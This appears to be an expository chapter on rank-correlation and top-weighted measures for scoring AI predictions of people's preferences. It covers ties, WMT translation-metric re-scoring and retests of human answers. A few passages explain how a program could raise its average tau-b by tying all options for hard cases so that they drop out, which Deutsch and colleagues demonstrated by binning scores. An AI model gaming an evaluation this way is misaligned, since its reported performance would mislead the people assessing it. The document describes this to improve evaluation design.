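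In *RAGEAR*, Granata, Lamazzi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends university courses. They first asked 20 people and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to rate how relevant the recommended courses were to students' queries. The rankings implied by the two sets of ratings had a mean rho of 0.8 and a mean "normalized" RBO of about 0.96 at p = 0.9. Because of this agreement, they let the model judge the full set of 152 queries. They don't give the formula for the normalisation, however, which makes the RBO figure hard to interpret.

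If the lists had five courses and no ties, a score of 0.96 would be 78% of the way from chance to perfection on the ordinary extrapolated scale. It would be 91% on Kriebel's scale and 94% on the scale that runs from the lowest possible score to the highest. The conclusion is much the same on all three scales, but it wouldn't be for a less impressive score. A score of 0.80 would be slightly below chance on the first scale and 71% of the way to perfection on the last.

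### Top-weighted versions of tau

Tau can also be made to favour the top by weighting some pairs of options more than others. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed one such measure in 2008, AP correlation, named after average precision, a score for search results. Vezzuto (2025), in *Extending rank correlation coefficients to relevance profiles*, explains it as a random experiment. You pick an option at random from one list, then another from those above it, and check whether the second list has the pair in the same order. AP correlation is twice the probability that it does, minus one. Ordinary tau has the same interpretation, except that all pairs are equally likely to be picked. In AP correlation, the option in second place has only one option above it, so that single pair counts as much as the four pairs that the fifth-place option forms with those above it.

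Vigna's weighted tau gives each option a weight that depends on its place, usually one divided by the place. A pair's weight is the sum of its two options' weights. The final score is the average of two calculations, one using the places from each list.

| | Tau | AP correlation, going down the person's list | AP correlation, going down the predicted list | Weighted tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
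| Prediction 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Prediction 3 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Prediction 4 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Both measures score the two swaps differently. Like tau, they give a reversed ranking −1 and, as Vezzuto notes, random rankings 0 on average. This makes them easier to interpret than RBO for short, complete rankings of the same options.

AP correlation depends on which list supplies the places, as prediction 4 shows. If the places come from the person's list, the misplaced favourite is first, and every option below it has one wrong comparison. If they come from the predicted list, the favourite is last and the error affects only that place, so the score rises from −0.04 to 0.50. A paper that reports AP correlation therefore has to state which list it used. Weighted tau avoids the problem by averaging over the two lists.

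Whether random rankings score zero on average depends on how the weights are built. They do if the weights use places from one list at a time, because a random ranking is then equally likely to have any given pair right or wrong. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) examines versions whose weights use an option's places in both lists at once, so an option near the top of either list gets a large weight. Two random rankings usually have different options at the top, so the pairs with the most weight tend to be in opposite orders in the two lists, and the average score can fall well below zero.

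Lombardo demonstrates this with a ranking of almost 1,400 films, based on viewers' ratings. A random order had an ordinary tau of 0.02. Its weighted tau was −0.28 when the weights fell in proportion to the place and −0.53 when they fell roughly with the square of the place. Lombardo corrects this with a function that adjusts the scores so that random rankings average zero. It leaves scores of −1 and 1 unchanged and preserves the order of the scores. After this standardisation, the random order had weighted taus of 0.001 and 0.015.

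### Discounted gain

All the measures so far use only the order of the options. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also uses how much each option is worth to the person. It divides each option's gain, such as the person's rating, by a number that grows slowly with the option's predicted place, usually log₂(place + 1). It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for the ideal order.

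NDCG can therefore give different scores to errors that tau and rho score the same. For the person who gave four chatbots 95, 94, 20 and 10 points, a prediction that swaps the first two gets 0.998 and one that swaps the second and third gets 0.943.

NDCG scores still fall in the upper part of the scale. In this example, the complete reversal scores 0.66 and a random order averages 0.83. Both values depend on the person's ratings as well as the number of options. If someone gave one chatbot 100 points and the others none, a random order would average 0.64. An AI can therefore get a higher NDCG for one participant than for another just because the first liked everything. Correcting each person's score for chance before averaging would remove this effect, but the correction fails for people who rate everything the same, since every order is then ideal.

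NDCG also needs the ratings. If a study collected only rankings, its researchers have to invent the gains. Using 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for five options, for instance, assumes equal steps in value between neighbouring places.

### How much more should first place count?

The usual discount in NDCG is 1 for first place and one half for third, so first place counts twice as much as third. Nothing in the mathematics supports that ratio over any other.

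The assumption is harder to see in average overlap because this measure weights all depths equally. If the AI correctly ranks the person's favourite first, that option counts at every depth, while the last option counts only at the last depth. The table shows how much each place contributes to the score of a perfect prediction.

| Place | Average overlap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
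| 1st | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| 2nd | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| 3rd | 16% | 7% | 18% |
| 4th | 9% | 3% | 15% |
| 5th | 4% | 1% | 13% |

Average overlap therefore counts first place almost three times as much as third and eleven times as much as fifth. Such choices of weights can change a score considerably. In Lombardo's test on films, one of the rankings came from later ratings, reduced to "OK" or "not OK". Its standardised weighted tau was 0.39 with the gentler weights and 0.70 with the steeper ones, even though standardisation had put the zero in the right place for both.

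The best argument for top weighting is that people often act only on the first option or two. Lombardo argues that a bad mistake at the top of a list of recommendations can make users lose trust, while a mistake further down may go unnoticed. In the film ranking, moving the last film to first place leaves the ordinary tau at 0.997, even though a viewer who followed the list would begin with the worst film.

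If the use is that definite, though, a simpler measure often fits it better, such as top-1 accuracy for a single choice or the overlap at depth 3 for a shortlist of three. A gradual weighting is most useful when nobody knows how far down the list the user will go. The p in RBO is then the probability that the user needs one more option, which researchers could estimate by watching users. Unlike search engines, most experiments that ask people to rank options have no real reader to model, so p = 0.9 is just a convention taken from web search.

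Vigna gives another reason to favour the top of the list, one that doesn't depend on how the ranking is used. Several methods of ranking the pages of English Wikipedia by importance produce nearly the same top twenty. Yet tau between two of them, the number of incoming links and Google's PageRank, is only 0.75, and it drops to 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. The order of these millions of obscure pages is mostly noise, which lowers the overall tau despite the agreement at the top. People may likewise choose their favourites with care and put the rest in almost any order. Researchers can test this assumption by asking a person for the same ranking again.

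Sometimes the person cares most about the bottom of the list. They may be content with any of four proposals but unable to accept the fifth. Prediction 2 puts the wrong proposal last and still gets an average overlap of 0.95. On a list of ten, swapping the ninth and tenth options lowers the score by only 0.01. A committee that wants to avoid serious opposition would learn almost nothing from this score.

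Researchers can deal with this by also calculating the measure with both lists reversed. Predictions 1 to 4 then have average overlaps of 0.95, 0.80, 0.53 and 0.58. Reporting the two results separately shows whether an AI can predict what a person wants, what they reject, or both. Neither result shows which items the person finds acceptable, because a ranking doesn't record that.

Top weighting also changes which ranking an uncertain AI should give. In the earlier example with three proposals, the AI gave probability 0.4 to A B C, 0.3 to B C A and 0.3 to C B A, and the best answer for tau and rho was B C A. For average overlap, these three rankings are equally good, each with an expected score of 0.70. For RBO, the best answer is A B C at every p below 1. An AI that maximises expected RBO will therefore recommend proposal A, although it gives a 60% probability that the person likes A least.

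## Ties: how the same data give different scores

The usual formulas for tau, rho and rank-biased overlap (RBO) assume that neither ranking contains ties, but people's answers often contain them. Statisticians have proposed several ways to score ties, and the choice among them can change a prediction's score from mediocre to perfect.

### Where ties come from

Suppose a person ranks four options with A first, B and C tied, and D last. The tie may reflect indifference, doubt or a coarse scale. Someone who rates five statements using only the top two points of a five-point scale must tie at least four of the ten pairs. The person may also never have ranked B against C, as happens when a researcher asks only for the best and worst of the four options.

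Follow-up questions could help show why a person tied two options. If the scale was too coarse, a finer one will separate them. If the person was unsure, more time or information may settle the doubt. If the person likes both equally, neither of these will break the tie, but a small improvement to one option will. A person who can't compare the two may remain undecided even after that improvement.

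Some studies require a strict order with no ties, which hides the person's indifference without removing it. If the person is indifferent between B and C and orders them at random, the recorded ranking is A B C D half the time and A C B D the other half. An AI that predicts A B C D then gets a tau of 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, an average of 0.83. No AI can average more than that, even one that knows everything about the person's tastes. If the person cares only about A and orders the other three at random, the best possible average is 0.50.

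The full rankings that Luo and colleagues collected for *ValuePilot* contain no ties, but their 40 participants may still have been indifferent between some options. People don't always order such options at random. If they tend to put the option they read first ahead of its equal, an AI that favours the first option on the same list will match them for a reason unrelated to their preferences.

### Four formulas for one case

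When a study does allow ties, each pair of options falls into one of five groups. It can be concordant, discordant, tied by the person only, tied by the AI only, or tied by both. The formulas differ in what they do with the last three groups:

tau-a = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs the person orders × pairs the AI orders)

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

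tie-aware accuracy = (concordant + tied by both) / all pairs

Tau-a uses the ordinary formula without adjusting for ties. Tau-b reduces the denominator to account for ties in each ranking. Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, ignores every pair that is tied in either ranking. Tie-aware accuracy is the only one of the four that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success.

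The table scores five predictions for the person who puts A first, B and C level, and D last.

| Prediction | Concordant | Discordant | Tied by both | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B and C level, then D | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A B C D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A, then B, C and D level | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.67 |
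| A B D C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All four level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0.17 |

The first prediction is exactly right, but its tau-a is only 0.83, the same as for A B C D. Tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties, so it equals the average score against the person who had to give a strict order and tossed a coin to choose between B and C. An AI therefore gets no higher tau-a for predicting that the person likes B and C equally than for ranking one above the other.

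Gamma has the opposite weakness. The third prediction names the favourite and ties the rest, but it gets the same perfect score as the exact prediction. An AI that knew only that hardly anyone likes D could tie the other three options above it and also get a gamma of 1. The fourth prediction contains more information than the third and has more concordant pairs, but it makes one mistake. The two predictions get equal scores on tau-a and tie-aware accuracy, while the third scores higher on tau-b and gamma because it leaves options tied instead of risking a mistake.

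An uncertain AI therefore has a different best answer under each formula. To maximize tau-a, it should order every pair, because a guess that is right more often than wrong raises the expected score and a tie adds nothing. To maximize gamma, it should separate only the options it is surest about. To maximize tie-aware accuracy, it should leave a pair tied when a tie is more likely than either order.

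To calculate rho, researchers usually give tied options the average of the places they occupy, here 2.5 each for B and C. They then correlate the two sets of places directly, because the shortcut formula with squared differences is not exact when there are ties. The first four predictions then have a rho of 1, 0.95, 0.82 and 0.63.

Top-1 accuracy is ambiguous when the person ties two favourites. If A and B share first place among four options, a researcher can accept either as correct, which raises the chance level from 25% to 50%, or give half credit for either, which keeps it at 25%. A program that picks the first listed option with the highest rating applies a third rule, perhaps without its author noticing. If the AI also gives A and B equal top scores, the program picks the same option for both the person and the AI and records a success.

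Options left unranked can have an even larger effect. Suppose a person and an AI each rank their top three of ten options, and they pick the same three in opposite orders. If the researcher treats the other seven as tied for last in both lists, there are 21 concordant pairs, 3 discordant pairs and 21 pairs tied in both lists. Tie-aware accuracy is 0.93, tau-b is 0.75 and tau-a is 0.40. If the researcher scores only the three named options, tau is −1 and accuracy is 0. The first calculation mostly measures whether the AI found the right three options, and the second measures only whether it ordered them correctly.

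### When the score is undefined

If either the AI or the person ties all four options, tau-b is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Rho is also undefined, because identical ranks have no variation to correlate. Researchers usually leave such cases out of the average, so the results omit participants who like all the options equally.

An AI can raise its average tau-b by tying all the options for people who are hard to predict, because tau-b is then undefined and those people drop out of the average. Suppose an AI averages 0.6 for 60 people who are easy to predict and 0.1 for 40 who are hard, which makes 0.4 overall. If it ties all the options for the hard group, its average rises to 0.6. Entering a zero for every undefined case would prevent this, but it would also penalise an AI for correctly predicting that a person is indifferent between all the options.

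### Re-scoring translation programs

The main evidence on how much these rules matter in practice comes from machine translation. WMT, a yearly conference, holds a contest for programs that score translations automatically, and judges them by how well their scores agree with human ratings. The programs correspond to the AI in preference prediction, and the options are about 15 translations of the same sentence. The organisers compute the agreement for each sentence, then average it over all sentences.

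In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) re-scored the 2022 contest, in which expert translators had marked errors in English–German, Chinese–English and English–Russian translations. The experts' scores tied 53%, 42% and 44% of the pairs of translations, respectively, mostly because both translations had no errors. The programs' tie rates varied far more. For English–German, Metric-X, which gives finely graded scores, tied 0.7% of the pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6%.

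WMT had changed its formula several times by then. Its 2010 version treats a tie by the program as a mistake whenever the humans order the pair:

2010 formula = (concordant − discordant − tied by the program only) / pairs the humans order

In 2013 the organisers in effect used gamma. In 2014 they went back to the 2010 denominator but did not subtract the program's ties. They returned to the full 2010 formula in 2017 and changed to tau-b in 2021. In the four-option case, the prediction that puts A first and ties the rest scores 0.20 with the 2010 formula, 0.60 with the 2014 formula, 0.77 with tau-b and 1 with the 2013 formula.

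None of these formulas gives a program credit for predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, four of which the humans rate equally. One program reproduces the four-way tie and only swaps the other two, so it is right about 14 of the 15 pairs. Another puts all six in a strict order that is correct for every pair the humans rate differently but misses all the ties, so it is right about nine. Their tau-b scores are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, and the second program has the higher tau-a, at 0.60 to 0.47. Tie-aware accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues propose as a replacement, is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

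They also showed that a contestant could have exploited the undefined cases. They sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equally wide bins, so that translations of similar quality got identical scores. For many sentences, all the translations fell into one bin, so tau-b was undefined and those sentences were left out of the average. The average rose greatly, although the binned scores contained less information.

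The real contest had the same problem without any cheating. A program called MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X led with 0.296.

Tie-aware accuracy always has a value, but by itself it puts programs with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, because they almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step they call tie calibration, which treats any two scores closer together than a threshold as a tie. For each program, they try every score difference that occurs in the data as the threshold and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. The table shows the effect on some of the English–German results, with each program's rank among the 18 compared.

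| Program | Pairs it ties | Tau-b | 2010 formula | Tie-aware accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| Always predicts a tie | 100% | 0 (17th) | −1 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

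Changing only the formula moved GEMBA-GPT-4 from first place to fifteenth. The negative scores don't mean that GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe ranked translations backwards. When Deutsch and colleagues broke MaTESe's ties at random, which adds no information, its score under the 2010 formula rose from −0.459 to about 0.15.

The last row shows why any tie-aware accuracy should be compared with the score for always predicting a tie. Here, a program can get 53.4% that way without looking at the translations, and the best program gets 60.5%. The always-tie score equals the share of pairs that the humans tied, so it differs between datasets. A random strict order would get only about half of the remaining pairs right, or 23% of all pairs. Calibration also keeps programs from scoring much below the always-tie score, because a wide enough threshold turns nearly every pair into a tie. REUSE had a tau-b of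 −0.074, slightly worse than random, and still reached 53.4% after calibration.

The threshold has drawbacks. If scores up to one point apart count as tied, then 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 does not tie with 3, so the result is no longer a ranking. A threshold may also fail to carry over to new data. For BLEURT-20, another scoring program, a threshold chosen on the 2021 English–German data changed the 2022 accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese–English it transferred badly, perhaps because the humans had tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues defend choosing the threshold on the test data as a fair way to compare programs. An AI that predicts a new person's ranking has no such data, so a realistic test would choose the threshold using data from other people or earlier answers from the same person.

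### What the field has used since

WMT adopted tie-aware accuracy with calibration for individual translations in 2023. It was still one of the two main measures in the 2025 contest, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The other measure, from *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), compares whole translation systems. It uses a degree of confidence instead of drawing a sharp line between a tie and a preference.

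For each pair of systems, Thompson and colleagues calculate one p-value from the human ratings and another from the program's scores. The p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. The program's credit for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human ratings give 0.5 and the program's scores give 0.03, the credit is only 0.53, because the program's scores clearly separate two systems that the human ratings do not.

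This made comparisons between programs more precise. On the English–German data from 2022, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 programs only 11 different scores, including a five-way tie. The graded version gave each program its own score, and across the datasets it detected 31% more statistically significant differences between programs. It can't be applied directly to preference prediction, because the p-values require many ratings of each system. Ranking four chatbots once doesn't show how sure a person is about each pair, though repeated answers would.

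*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes another method, which correlates the differences between scores within pairs so that the size of a difference counts as well as its direction. It compares this method with tie-aware accuracy on WMT data, partly by checking where each one places programs that see only the source text or only the translation, which should rank low. But the paper acknowledges that nobody knows the true ranking of the programs, so it can't say definitively which method is better. Deutsch and colleagues likewise say they know of no way to prove that their proposal is fairer.

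Re-scoring studies can show that a result depends on the tie rule and expose a rule that rewards a program for discarding information, but they can't show what raters meant by a tie. In translation the meaning is fairly clear, since most ties are between two translations in which an expert found no errors, and it makes sense to reward a program for detecting that. But a person who gives two chatbots the same rating may mean any of several things.

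WMT has since made the meaning even more explicit. One of its 2026 tasks requires programs to identify error-free translations directly. WMT (2026) counts a translation as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors in it. The organisers warn participants to check the 85-point threshold before applying it to ratings from other sources.

### Ties in rank-biased overlap

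The right way to calculate RBO also depends on what a tie means. Corsi and Urbano distinguish three versions. The first follows Webber, Moffat and Zobel, who treated tied options as sharing a place, like two athletes who both finish second. The other two assume that a strict order exists but is unknown. The a-version averages RBO over all possible ways of breaking the ties, as tau-a does for tau. The b-version corrects for the information lost through ties, as tau-b does, so that a ranking compared with itself always scores 1.

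Applied to the four-option case, with p = 0.5, the three versions give the following extrapolated scores.

| Prediction | Shared places | a-version | b-version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B and C level, then D | 1 | 0.938 | 1 |
| A B C D | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| A, then B, C and D level | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.971 |

The scores differ because some depths cut through a group of tied options. At depth 2, the person's list contains A and one of B and C. The first version counts both B and C as present, while the other two count each as half present. Under the b-version, the AI that ties B, C and D scores slightly higher than the one that predicts A B C D. Under the a-version, A B C D scores clearly higher, but predicting the person's tie exactly earns no extra credit.

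Corsi and Urbano recommend the first version when ties mean equality and one of the others when they mean uncertainty. They say the a-variants were designed for comparing a ranking with a reference, and the b-variants for measuring agreement when neither ranking is the reference. That seems to favour tau-a and the a-version for scoring an AI against a person. But this argument assumes that the person's ties hide a strict order. If the person is indifferent between the tied items, no such order exists, and an AI that also ties them deserves credit that the a-variants can't give.

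Researchers often avoid the question by breaking ties arbitrarily. Corsi and Urbano measured the effect on rankings from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests. Ties appeared in 72% of the rankings from its 2009 to 2014 web search tests. They compared breaking ties at random with breaking them by document identification number. At p = 0.9, the two RBO scores differed by more than 0.01 in 10% of the TREC comparisons and in 66% of the comparisons using artificial rankings with more ties.

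Breaking ties by identification number also inflates the scores, because it puts documents that both rankings tie into the same order in each. In the four-option case, suppose the AI puts A first and ties B, C and D, and a program breaks all ties alphabetically. Both lists become A B C D, and tau is 1. With reverse alphabetical order, tau would be 0.33. The average over all possible fixed orders is 0.67, compared with 0.50 when the program breaks ties at random, independently for each ranking. Spreadsheets and sorting functions that keep tied rows in their original order can produce this error even if nobody chose a tie-breaking rule.

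Corsi and Urbano then compared RBO after random tie-breaking with their three versions. Among 9,256 pairs of TREC rankings with ties, the choice of method changed the score by more than 0.1 in about 4% of cases and by 0.01 to 0.1 in about another 8%. In the artificial rankings, about 70% of the scores changed by more than 0.01. The average changes were small, at no more than 0.02 for the TREC data, but a few scores moved from one end of the scale to the other, mostly when nearly everything in the rankings was tied. Ties near the top had the most effect. These lists had dozens or hundreds of items, so the percentages don't carry over to rankings of four or five options, where a single tie takes up much more of the list.

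### Two rules in late 2026

Practice still varies, as two evaluations from late 2026 show. Both compare a ranking from an AI with a human one and report a "Kendall's tau", though neither tests predictions of one person's preferences.

Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, tested a method for correcting language models on questions with several plausible answers. The human ranking orders answers by how many people gave them, and answers given by the same number of people tie. The authors count a pair of answers as concordant if the human and model rankings order it the same way or both tie it, and as discordant otherwise. Their tau is the share of concordant pairs, so it is the same as tie-aware accuracy and runs from 0 to 1. If an answer appears in only one ranking, they put it in a last-place group in the other.

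*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for programs that grade long research reports written by AI systems. The organisers compared the programs' scores with human scores on 16 reports for each of 40 questions. They report tau-b, rho with tied reports given the average of their places, and tie-aware accuracy, which they call "accuracy".

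| | Tau in Qiu and colleagues | Tau in the AEOLLM-2 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | tie-aware accuracy | tau-b |
| Range | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Random strict order, no ties in the data | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, then B, C and D level | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All four level | 0.17 | undefined |

The same number can therefore mean different things. With no ties, a score of 0.70 in the first column corresponds to an ordinary tau of 0.40. One uncorrected model that Qiu and colleagues tested scored 0.15, which on their scale means that 85% of the pairs disagreed, whereas a tau-b of 0.15 would indicate weak positive agreement.

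In the contest, the two rules ranked two teams in opposite orders on the same data. For readability, IITBHU had a tau-b of 0.361 and an accuracy of 55.4%, while RSLIR had a lower tau-b, 0.277, but a higher accuracy, 63.4%. Without ties, accuracy would be (tau + 1)/2, or 68.1% for IITBHU and 63.9% for RSLIR. RSLIR's actual accuracy is close to that figure, so neither its scores nor the human ones can have tied many pairs. IITBHU's much larger shortfall must therefore come mostly from ties in its own scores. Another team in the contest identified such ties as a major source of error.

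Researchers could make such results comparable by publishing, for each ranking, how many pairs fall into each of the five groups. Anyone could then calculate tau-a, tau-b, gamma and tie-aware accuracy from these counts. To find out which measure fits a person's ties, researchers would have to ask what the person means by them, for instance by offering "equally good" and "can't decide" as separate answers.

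## What repeated questioning shows about noise in people's rankings

Someone who ranks four chatbots today may rank them differently next week, even if the chatbots haven't changed. An AI that predicts next week's order perfectly would then lose points when scored against today's order. All the measures so far treat the reference ranking as correct. Researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again to find out how far that is true.

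Recent retests mostly repeat ordinary survey questions or choices between two options, not full rankings. The two-option choices are still relevant because a full ranking can be split into pairs.

### One choice, repeated up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared to keep people from recognising the repeats. They analysed the 19 people in the first study and 52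 in the second who had answered at least half the questions.

Stability is the share of a person's answers that matched the choice they made more often. The second study repeated six choices between patients, three easy and three hard. On the easy ones, over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and stability was at least 99%. On the hard ones, the more popular patient got between 53% and 72% of the answers, and average stability was 86% to 88%, with individuals ranging from 50%, an even split, to 100%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

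Stability of 87% means that an AI that always named the person's usual choice would be right 87% of the time. This figure is slightly too high because the usual choice is identified from the same answers used to calculate it. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would have an average stability of 59%, not 50%. A person who makes their usual choice 87% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 77% of the time.

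People answered the easy choices consistently, but almost everybody answers them the same way, so they are nearly useless for testing whether an AI has captured an individual's preferences. The choices that distinguish one person from another are also the ones on which people change their answers when asked again.

In Boerstler and colleagues' study, whether people changed their answers seemed to depend more on how close the decision was than on haste or slips. On one hard choice, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. To measure closeness, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used the weights to calculate how differently that person valued the two patients. On the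 hard choices, the correlation between this difference and stability was 0.54. If the same holds for longer lists, people will mostly swap options that they value almost equally.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The six-point gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less of this error.

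### Wavering or a change of mind

With 52 people, it is hard to tell who was wavering and who had changed their mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient.

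The time between answers can help separate the two explanations. Someone who only wavers should contradict themselves as often within an hour as after two weeks, while someone whose view is changing should agree more with their recent answers than with their old ones. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

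The average combines people who behaved differently. The researchers split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to the repeated choices were and once by how stable their models were. The 147 people who were stable on both counts relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, as did the 49 with stable answers but unstable models. The 55 with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout. The 153 who were unstable on both counts kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

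Even these patterns have more than one explanation. A person who starts with eight features and ends with three may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, because the choices don't include people's reasons.

These differences also affect an AI's measured accuracy. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. A low score for one participant may therefore reflect that person's instability rather than a failure to learn their values. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also increased with the number of questions since training, as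 expected if some of these people really were changing.

### Retests of broader surveys

Kidney allocation is an unfamiliar problem for most people, so their answers may be unusually inconsistent. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of questions, surveying 2,058 Americans in four waves. The last wave, about two weeks after the third, repeated 88 questions, grouped into 17 tasks. Eleven of the tasks compared groups that saw different versions of a question, and each person saw the same version both times. The tasks included judging risks, choosing between gambles and deciding whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price.

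For a question with two options, self-consistency was 1 if a person's two answers matched and 0 if they didn't. For a numerical question, it was 1 minus the distance between the answers as a share of the possible range. Average self-consistency over the 17 tasks was 81.7%. Random answers would have scored 59.2% against the originals, so people were a little over halfway from chance to perfect consistency.

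Much of this inconsistency cancels out in a group. The average demand curves, which show how many people would buy at each price, were practically identical in the two waves. An AI could therefore use these data to predict the group's behaviour almost perfectly, but it could not predict any one member's nearly as accurately.

How consistent people seem also depends on the measure. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had them answer several questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. In a group of 200 participants, people chose exactly the same answer on a 44-question personality test 58% of the time, and the correlation between a person's two sets of answers was 0.71. When the researchers combined the questions into scores for five traits, the correlation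 across people was 0.88. An AI's score therefore has to be compared with a self-consistency figure calculated in the same way.

These figures leave out everyone who didn't come back. Toubia and colleagues lost 451 of the 2,509 people who completed their first wave, and Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 of 1,410. If careful people are more likely to return, a typical participant in a one-off study is less consistent than these retests suggest.

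### Catching people who rank at random

Some people click through a ranking question without considering the options. A survey can estimate how many in a single session by including a ranking question with a known answer.

A survey of 1,082 American adults did this. The main question asked people to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. Another asked them to rank household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state from smallest to largest. This second question had the correct answer for 754 people, or 69.7%. A random ranking of four options is right once in 24 attempts, so some of the 754 were just lucky. If everyone who answers seriously gets the order right, the share of random responses s follows from:

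s = 1 − (share correct − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24)

This gives 31.6%. Assuming that the same share of people answered the main question at random, researchers can remove their effect from any average:

corrected average = (observed average − s × average for random rankings) / (1 − s)

The survey has to show each person the options in a new random order. People who rank carelessly often leave the list as they found it, and shuffling makes every order equally common among them. In the raw answers, party seemed to matter about as much as race, but the corrected results showed that people rarely put their party first.

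The method doesn't identify who answered at random, so it can correct the average across a study but not one person's ranking. Dropping everyone who fails a separate attention check is a poor substitute, because in the same survey the correlation between two such checks was only 0.25. Many people who were careless on one check were careful on the other. The known-answer question also doesn't show whether a person is undecided, since someone may put a household before a state every time and still be unable to decide between race and gender.

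### How noise moves each measure

Random responses pull every measure towards its chance level. If a share s of the reference rankings is random, the expected score is:

expected score = (1 − s) × score on the other rankings + s × chance level

If a share s of the reference rankings is random, tau and rho are multiplied by 1 − s, because their chance level is zero. Top-1 accuracy moves towards its chance level of 1/n, where n is the number of options, and average overlap moves towards (n + 1)/(2n). For example, if 30% of the reference rankings of four options are random, an AI with a tau of 0.50 on the genuine rankings will have a tau of 0.35 overall. A top-1 accuracy of 60% will fall to 49.5%, and an average overlap of 0.80 will fall to 0.75. Average overlap falls least because its chance level is already 0.63. After correction for chance, all four measures shrink by 30%.

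Random responses shrink the difference between two AIs' expected scores on a given measure, so a study with 30% random responses needs roughly twice as many trials to detect it. They don't change which AI has the higher expected score.

This holds only if the AI's prediction is independent of the person's random response, which may not be true if the AI and the person both favour the options they read first.

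When a person wavers between particular options, some measures change more than others. The table shows the average scores of an AI that always predicts a person's true order, A B C D, under four kinds of noise.

| Noise in the person's answers | Tau | Rho | Top-1 | Exact match | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of rankings are random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Every ranking swaps one random pair of neighbours | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.85 |
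| First two options in random order | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Last two options in random order | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

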